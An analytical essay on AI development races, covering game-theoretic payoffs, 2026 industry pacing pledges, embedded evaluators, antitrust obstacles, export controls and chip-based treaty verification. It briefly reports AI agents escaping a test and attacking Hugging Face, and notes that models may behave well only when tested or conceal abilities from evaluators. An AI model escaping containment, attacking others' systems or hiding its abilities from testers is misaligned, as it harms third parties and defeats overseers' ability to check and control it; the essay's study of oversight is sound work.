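Examples of companies cooperating when they all benefit are easier to find than examples of companies giving up an advantage. OpenAI, where all three authors worked, pointed to Risk Salon, which holds events where people from different companies who work on fraud, risk and compliance share lessons that help them all. But attending such an event requires little sacrifice from a company, so it is weak evidence that the company would delay a valuable product.

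Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth as much as people assume. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. Competition in AI may also have no end point. If so, a developer would lose less by slowing down for a few months than the word "race" implies, and rivals would have repeated chances to reward or punish each other.

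### Trapped or mistaken?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the race to build it is a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races is choosing sensibly in a bad situation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that supporters of racing, who see a prisoner's dilemma, have the payoffs wrong. It argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest because it is so dangerous and so likely to make opponents race too.

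Whether a developer gains by joining a rival's race depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds. The worked example assumes that it adds none, so the developer can't make itself safer by holding back. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 20 per cent risk and two create a risk of *q*. Pacing while the rival races brings −4 and joining brings 5 − 25*q*, so joining is better only if *q* is below 36 per cent. If the second racer raises the risk to 25 per cent, the developer is trapped, because it still does better by racing. At 40 per cent, racing would be a mistake, because the developer would do better to pace even if its rival didn't.

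Better information is enough to change the behavior of a developer that races by mistake, but one trapped by competition needs different incentives. The 2013 race model gives some support to the idea that a second racer can add a lot of risk, because the leader cuts its precautions when a competitor is close behind. But if the main danger comes from a capability that the leader will reach anyway, a distant follower adds little risk by continuing.

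Evidence also suggests that people race for reasons other than careful calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but the risk to the player who chose it built up, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. Participants' unsafe choices reflected early momentum, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk.

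An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also puts the risk only on the unsafe developer. This limits what either model can show about a disaster that would harm everyone. A company has a strong reason to avoid an accident that would hurt only itself, but others would bear part of the harm from a shared disaster.

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race between the United States and China: losing it, provoking a war and losing control of AI far more intelligent than people. Fear of losing is a reason to race, but war and loss of control would hurt both sides and are reasons to hold back. Which game a government thinks it is in can therefore depend on how it weighs these dangers.

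A government might consider defeat as bad as catastrophe. In the worked example at 20 per cent risk, suppose that a government that paces alone gets −20 whether or not there is a disaster. To choose pacing, it would then have to be 91 per cent sure that its rival would pace too, instead of 67 per cent. This is still an assurance game, but few rivals trust each other that much.

Some supporters of racing accept that AI is dangerous and see this as a reason to get ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. In the 2013 model, too, a leader with a larger margin can take more precautions. But the model doesn't show that a country can get such a margin without making its rival speed up. Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that China would accept an American lead.

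They dispute that the two countries are already racing to superintelligence. They think China isn't obviously trying to get there first, but may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it is. In an assurance game, a false belief that a rival is racing can start a race. That belief may be hard to dispel, because a government's public behaviour is imperfect evidence of what it is doing in secret.

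### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to measure how bad a tragedy AI competition is. His framework has five conditions: several independent players, choices that harm others, a reason to defect whatever the others do, a better outcome if everyone cooperates, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He grades each condition as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of the five grades, which is the fifth root of their product.

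| Condition | Climate change | Nuclear security | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm to others | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reason to defect | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss from not cooperating | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Difficulty of enforcement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Index** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **3,981** |

The AI score is for systems at or beyond human level. It is about four times the scores for climate change and nuclear security, although Dasdan calls the difference "orders of magnitude". He scores today's competition at roughly 1,000, but his grades for it (four high and one extreme) produce about 1,585.

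Even the factor of four comes mostly from the scale. Each grade is ten times the one below it, so the index amounts to an average of the grades. If low counts as 1 and extreme as 4, advanced AI averages 3.6 and the other two average 3. If each grade were only twice the one below it, AI would score about 1.5 times as high as the other two. Lowering AI's three extreme grades to high would eliminate the difference.

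These grades are one person's judgements, and nobody has tested whether they predict how hard a problem is to solve. Bank runs score 1,000, the same as climate change, even though deposit insurance has largely solved them for ordinary depositors. Bank runs also don't fit the framework well. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, so a bank run is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

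Dasdan's treatment of AI has a similar problem. He writes that players in a tragedy "are not making mistakes", because defecting is each player's best choice whatever the others do. But he also argues that the danger gives winning the AI race a negative value, even for the winner. If that is true and mutual restraint has a positive value, a developer whose rivals hold back should hold back too. Defecting is then not always the best choice, so his proof that everyone must race no longer applies.

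The index is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. It highlights obstacles such as enforcement, and a reader who disagrees with a grade can see how much that grade matters. Dasdan also names evidence that would count against his framework, including a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers, or a global cap on computing power that nobody breaks.

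## Whether AI developers can govern themselves

Frontier developers have some of the advantages that helped villages and nuclear operators govern themselves. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their leaders know one another. The companies release new models every few months, so each has many chances to respond to the others. They also suffer from one another's accidents. When OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the whole industry came under pressure. Small groups that deal with each other repeatedly can limit how much they take from a pasture, so perhaps these companies can agree to pace AI development.

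### Pledges and acts in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule protects Anthropic from losing its position during a pause. But if two evenly matched companies both followed it, neither would pause, even if each would prefer that both pause.

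In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge helps in an assurance game, but the statement did not commit any company to anything.

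On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, describes his three steps:

1. Each company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its systems and staff, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
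2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on development.
3. Governments extend the limits to the rest of the world, including authoritarian states.

The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised evaluators with the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (also called xAI) makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, took a different view. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him as saying that companies shouldn't release a product if they aren't confident it is safe. That advice would not have prevented the July attack, since most of the agents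 involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It commits each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee these measures (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

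The companies met White House officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), they agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for the controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

| Pledge or proposal | What had followed by 3 December |
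|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with access like an employee's | Six evaluators had it from October |
| OpenAI: the same | Four assessments with narrower access, agreed in November |
| Amodei: common limits on development | Talks on safety, but no announced limit |
| The Accord: controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | Deadlines in December and January |

Some companies did slow down for a time. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack and lost time in a close race. But it was responding to its own failure, and it had no assurance that its rivals would slow down too. A developer that is willing to pause for a few weeks to repair its security may not be willing to stay behind for a year.

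### The developers against Ostrom's principles

The table below judges the companies by whether they could sustain an agreement on pacing, which is harder than running a safety programme.

| Principle | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Absent |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Absent |
| Users help to change the rules | Met |
| Monitors answer to the users | Partly met |
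| Penalties start small and rise | Absent |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | Absent |
| Governments let users organise | Partly met |
| Several levels of governance | Partly met |

In the local commons that Baggio and colleagues examined, groups with fewer than six of the eleven principles rarely succeeded. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because nobody has tested the principles on an industry like theirs. Some of the principles they lack would also be much easier to put in place than others.

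### Who is inside the boundary

Frontier developers have no way to keep newcomers out, and an agreement among them to do so would probably be illegal. The cost of chips and data centres keeps the leading group small, but it does not stop others from following closely.

Many of the followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these were about four months behind the frontier. If the leaders stopped completely and the others continued at the same rate, the others would catch up in four months. If the leaders merely slowed to a fraction *r* of their normal speed, a gap of *g* months would close after

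*g*/(1 − *r*)

months. At 60 per cent of full speed, a four-month gap would last ten months. At 80 per cent, it would last twenty.

This probably understates how long the leaders could slow down, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from. But it gives an idea of how little time a few companies could gain without the others. The leaders would also find it harder to keep their promises as the gap narrowed, because each would expect the other leaders to speed up again.

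Six companies signed the Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips to the others. Schulman's company did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared Amodei's proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. If companies agreed on limits without Chinese developers, they could not expect those developers to observe them.

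### Rules without a limit

A pacing agreement must specify what it limits, just as a grazing agreement limits the number of cows. Holland & Knight describe one option, a set of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met specified standards for alignment (behaving as its developers intend) before continuing development. Companies could instead limit the computing power they use in training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

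Checkpoints are tied closely to the danger but depend on tests, and a model may behave well only because it is being tested. Computing power is easier to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous systems. In Törbel, a family could graze only as many cows on the shared meadows as it could feed in winter, a limit that was easy to check and kept the herd small enough for the land. Nobody has found a measure for AI that is as easy to check and as closely tied to the danger.

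The burden would also fall unevenly. A checkpoint stops the leader first, while a company four months behind can carry on until it reaches the same level. The leader gives up its advantage in return for the follower's promise to stop later, so the leader is the one that has to trust the other.

The developers have a large say in any rules that emerge. The Accord provides for them to meet and set standards and best practices, so they can use what they learn. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the companies. Under Stern's revised principles, those people would also take part in the decisions.

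AI oversight already has several levels, from board committees to a White House task force, but they don't yet support one another as Valencia's do. A board committee can make its own company slow down, but it can't tell whether rivals will do the same, and the White House has not offered to arrange that.

### What evaluators were promised and what they got

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its work. On 15 October it announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

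Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic had apparently wanted more control than this. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

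METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Other evaluators have less access than METR. In September Anthropic said that specialists from the consulting company Accenture would also have access "comparable to an employee's", but a month later only METR had it. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include economic independence, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition when the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in expanding this kind of evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and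 needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, fall further short of what Altman promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets out their terms on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
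| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessments are useful because the assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see, including unfinished models and training data. But none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and all have less freedom to look around than an employee. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. The assessments may well satisfy the Accord, which lets each company decide the scope of an audit. Mowshowitz argues that they don't satisfy Altman's pledge, and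 on the published terms he is right. OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still grant more access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own examiners, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave.

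In the review by Cox and colleagues, success was most strongly associated with having monitors who answered to the users of the shared resource. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent would be an evaluator that answered to all the developers or to the public. A company that could be harmed by an accident at OpenAI has no say in who inspects OpenAI.

To support a pacing agreement, evaluators would also have to report different facts. METR studies how dangerous Anthropic's models are, but rivals would need to know how fast Anthropic was developing them. Anthropic considers details of its computing power and training too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator could protect those details by reporting only whether a company had kept to a limit, as the sensor at the missile factory gate did, but the companies would first have to agree on the limit.

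### What a defector would lose

In the worked example with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, a penalty had to exceed 2.5 to deter racing. At present a company that broke a promise to pace would face no fine, and no authority could suspend its work. The quoted terms of the Accord include no penalty either.

A developer with weaker safety practices could still lose staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their preferences may well persuade a company to publish a report or let in an outside evaluator. Those preferences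 are less likely to outweigh the profits from releasing a much better model first.

OpenAI's treatment of its evaluators is a small test of whether breaking a promise has serious consequences for a developer. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said publicly that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full. So far the known consequence for OpenAI is criticism of this kind.

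Two state governments have more power over OpenAI. When it became a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. This requirement might make OpenAI more careful, but it doesn't bind OpenAI's rivals. A penalty on only one developer can leave it pacing alone, which is the worst position in the example.

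AI companies also haven't appointed anyone to settle disputes between them. Suppose OpenAI and Google agreed to limit the size of training runs, and OpenAI then began one that Google thought was too large. Google could complain to the press or speed up its own work. An arbitrator with access to both companies could decide the matter in days.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation that would supply some of the missing parts, and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The Accord's signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law. Legislation would provide penalties, but the companies would then no longer govern themselves as Valencia's farmers do.

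### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments should let users organise. For AI companies, the obstacle is antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from acting together in ways that harm their customers.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to pace AI development as a restriction of output, in which case a safety justification would be very unlikely to make it legal. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided its own timetable.

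Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would have to show that their agreement made the market work better, rather than that it made the world safer.

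On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Their evidence includes the July statement and the public replies to Amodei's essay. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

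The suit looks weak on the published facts, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement and "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk to anything specific. But even a weak suit can discourage companies from making a real agreement, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

The worked example shows how much this could matter. The law lets a developer pace alone, which brings it −1 or −4, but threatens the outcome in which both pace and each gets 6. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, so that a lone racer gets 4, and that an agreement exposes each developer to an expected legal cost of *c*. Mutual pacing is then worth 6 − *c*, and racing pays better even against a rival that paces if

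6 − *c* < 4,

or *c* > 2. A legal cost above 2 would therefore turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies disagree about whether they need protection. Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In October, however, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together.

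Part of this disagreement is about two different activities, sharing warnings about dangerous models and coordinating development or releases. Companies can probably do the first already. Federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break antitrust law, and Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, has cited that statement as an example to follow. But according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

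A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same gap. As reported, it would make it safer for companies to warn each other, but it would not let them agree to slow down. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes the bill as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft by Chinese companies. Its supporters have added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

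Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reduce the risk of government action, but customers could still sue. Groups in Ostrom's laboratory experiments did much better once they could discuss a plan, but the plan that matters most for pacing AI development is one of the few things AI companies cannot discuss.

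### What the nuclear operators had

INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, had the support of a regulator that could close plants and an insurer that considered INPO's grades. Most of its members did not compete for customers.

Frontier developers have no such regulator. After the Accord, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework. Government scientists test many models before release, but they depend on companies to provide the models and can't license a developer or shut one down.

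AI companies also have no mutual insurer that charges careless members more, and one would be difficult to set up. An insurer can use decades of records to estimate how often a reactor valve sticks, but nobody has comparable records for loss of control over an AI system, and the worst losses might exceed what an insurer could pay. Insurance might still work for smaller accidents, such as an AI agent damaging another company's computers.

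The lack of rivalry would be hardest to reproduce. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers and compete for the same investors. Anthropic has taken the first formal step towards going public, and xAI has raised $20 billion to expand. Any developer could lose business by showing a competitor's engineers how it trains its models, which is one reason developers use outside evaluators instead of inspecting each other.

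Competition also weakens the argument that AI developers suffer from one another's accidents. The Three Mile Island accident could bring new regulation on every nuclear operator, but customers in Pennsylvania did not switch to a utility in California because of it. A customer who loses confidence in ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. An accident at one AI company may therefore harm its rivals' reputations and still increase their sales.

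### Would pacing protect the incumbents?

Critics of coordination think the companies would use safety to protect themselves from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said the requests for an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat digging". According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

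A company could gain from safety rules even if it sincerely believed in them. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a developer gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market by helping to set a safety threshold. The cost of meeting the threshold may also be a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $20 million evaluation would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The newsletter also notes that Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Alphabet hold stakes in Anthropic, so some of these rivals already profit from each other's success.

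Defenders reply that the rules need not apply to small companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting firms that are not at the frontier. A limit at the frontier would also hold back the leaders most at first and give challengers time to catch up, so it would be a poor way for the leaders to protect their position. Embedded evaluators require no agreement between competitors. The shared ownership also has an advantage, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that valued a rival's success more highly gave up less of its own safety to win.

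The reply is convincing about evaluators but less convincing about a permanent limit. Once the challengers had caught up with the leaders, everyone would be stuck at the same level, and the companies with the most customers and money would probably keep their advantage. Critics also have reason to distrust thresholds that the leading companies write for themselves, given how Responsible Care served the chemical industry. If an independent body set the thresholds, published its reasons and helped small developers pay for testing, the leading companies would have less opportunity to use the thresholds against newcomers. They would also lose some of the control over the rules that makes self-government attractive to them.

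## Whether states can bind one another on AI

An American law could fine OpenAI for breaking a limit on AI development, but it could not fine a developer in Beijing. China and the United States lead the field, so a worldwide limit would need both of them, and no authority above them can enforce it. Governments have managed without such an authority by making it expensive to stay out of an agreement, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did, or by limiting only what they could verify, as the superpowers did with weapons that each side could inspect or count from outside the other's territory.

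### Shared evidence and a safer product

The Montreal negotiators acted before anyone had proved what was destroying the ozone layer, but they had a measurement that any government could repeat. AI has no equivalent measurement. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI's capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Most thought it less likely, so a government that wants to keep developing AI can find experts who agree with it.

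Narrower questions about what a particular model can do are easier to settle. Testing institutes in two countries can give the same model the same task, such as breaking into a computer network, and compare the results. Governments that disagree about whether AI could escape human control might still agree that a particular model would help a criminal. But a treaty based on such tests would cover only the dangers people had thought to test for.

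Members of the Montreal Protocol could also give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators, because the damage to the ozone layer was a side effect of one way of keeping food cold. With AI, the ability that customers pay for is often the source of the danger. A model that can work unsupervised for days on a company's software can also spend days attacking somebody else's. Specialised systems could replace general ones in some jobs, such as translation, but a government that wants AI for military or economic advantage will want the most capable system it can get.

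AI developers might still find a substitute that is just as capable but reliably under control. The prospect of a limit on CFCs revived DuPont's search for other refrigerants, and the prospect of a limit on AI could similarly make safety research more profitable. However, DuPont had already identified promising chemicals in the 1970s, whereas nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI safe.

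### Export controls as a penalty

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence.

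Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible violations of export controls.

In November 2026 the department extended its controls to rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company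 based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total covers linked data centres that share work, so a customer gains nothing by spreading one job over several of them. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed before it started serving such customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government will presume that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers.

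These American controls hinder Chinese developers, but they don't give China a reason to join a treaty, because they would apply whatever China promised about AI safety. A penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends it. In the ten-country treaty example, the last country joined because it got 7.5 inside and 7.2 outside. If the other nine had kept up their restrictions after it joined, each reducing its benefit by 0.2, it would have got only 5.7 as a member (7.5 − 1.8) and would have stayed out.

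The restricted countries are Macau and the places under an American arms embargo, including China. A Chinese developer would face the same threshold even if it adopted every safety practice its American rivals use, while a careless developer in an unrestricted country would face none.

One proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace", is structured like the Montreal Protocol. As Hatz describes it, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. A country could get chips by joining, much as China and India got money for new equipment when they joined the protocol.

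The United States would have to give up part of its lead to offer China an end to the controls in return for a promise of restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the controls are meant to preserve that lead, lifting them would defeat their purpose.

The penalty may also be getting weaker. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Both sides have reasons to understate the controls' effect on China or overstate China's weakness, but they agree that China is moving towards making its own chips.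 Suppose the controls cost China 10 today and its own factories reduce that by 2 each year. An offer to lift them would be worth 10 now but only 4 in three years.

China can also retaliate, which few countries outside the Montreal Protocol could do with much effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had earlier banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs, and had only suspended the ban. The United States also can't maintain the controls entirely alone. Bills in the Senate would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

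### What inspectors could count

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Fujimoto and Benz list three further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, taken from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so developers can make advances in small laboratories. And AI changes so fast that negotiations may be out of date before they finish.

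Nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem by counting uranium and plutonium instead of looking for bombs. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, which are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking some nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

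Suppose two governments want to prevent training runs that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, then a run lasting 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) needs

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough to power tens of thousands of homes. An operation of that size is hard to hide completely, but each method of detecting it has gaps.

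| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip sales | A company buying enough chips for a large run | Smuggled or unregistered chips, and what owners do with the rest |
| Satellite images and power records | A large new data centre | Whether it trains models or serves customers; runs spread over small sites |
| Reports of large training runs | The plans of developers that report honestly | Runs that a developer hides or divides on paper |
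| Records kept by the chips | An undeclared run on declared chips | Anything on chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Tests of finished models | Dangerous abilities that the tests cover | Secret models, and abilities that a model conceals |

Reporting requirements are the easiest to introduce. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union requires companies to notify it of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But neither arrangement lets a rival government check what a company has reported.

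Records kept by the chips could provide that check. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and that the developer keep a full log of its declared training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints and repeat small parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched. A fingerprint that matched nothing in the log would reveal an undeclared run.

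Inspectors could find a large run by examining only a few chips. If a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, a random sample of ten has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.71¹⁰) of including at least one of those. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. A state could build a data centre in secret, as Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme, and China will find this easier as it makes more of its own chips.

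### Why a fixed limit loses its grip

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount they need falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how many chips it would take to train an equally capable model in 100 days, and the chance that checking a sample of ten of the company's 100,000 chips would detect the training.

| Years from now | Chips needed | Chance of catching the run |
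|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 97% |
| 1 | 9,700 | 64% |
| 2 | 3,200 | 28% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 10% |

Inspectors could restore the original odds by examining more chips, about 320 after three years. More seriously, the later runs would be legal because they would use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some months later, the run would need fewer than 750 chips and would also fall below the threshold of the American rule on rented computing.

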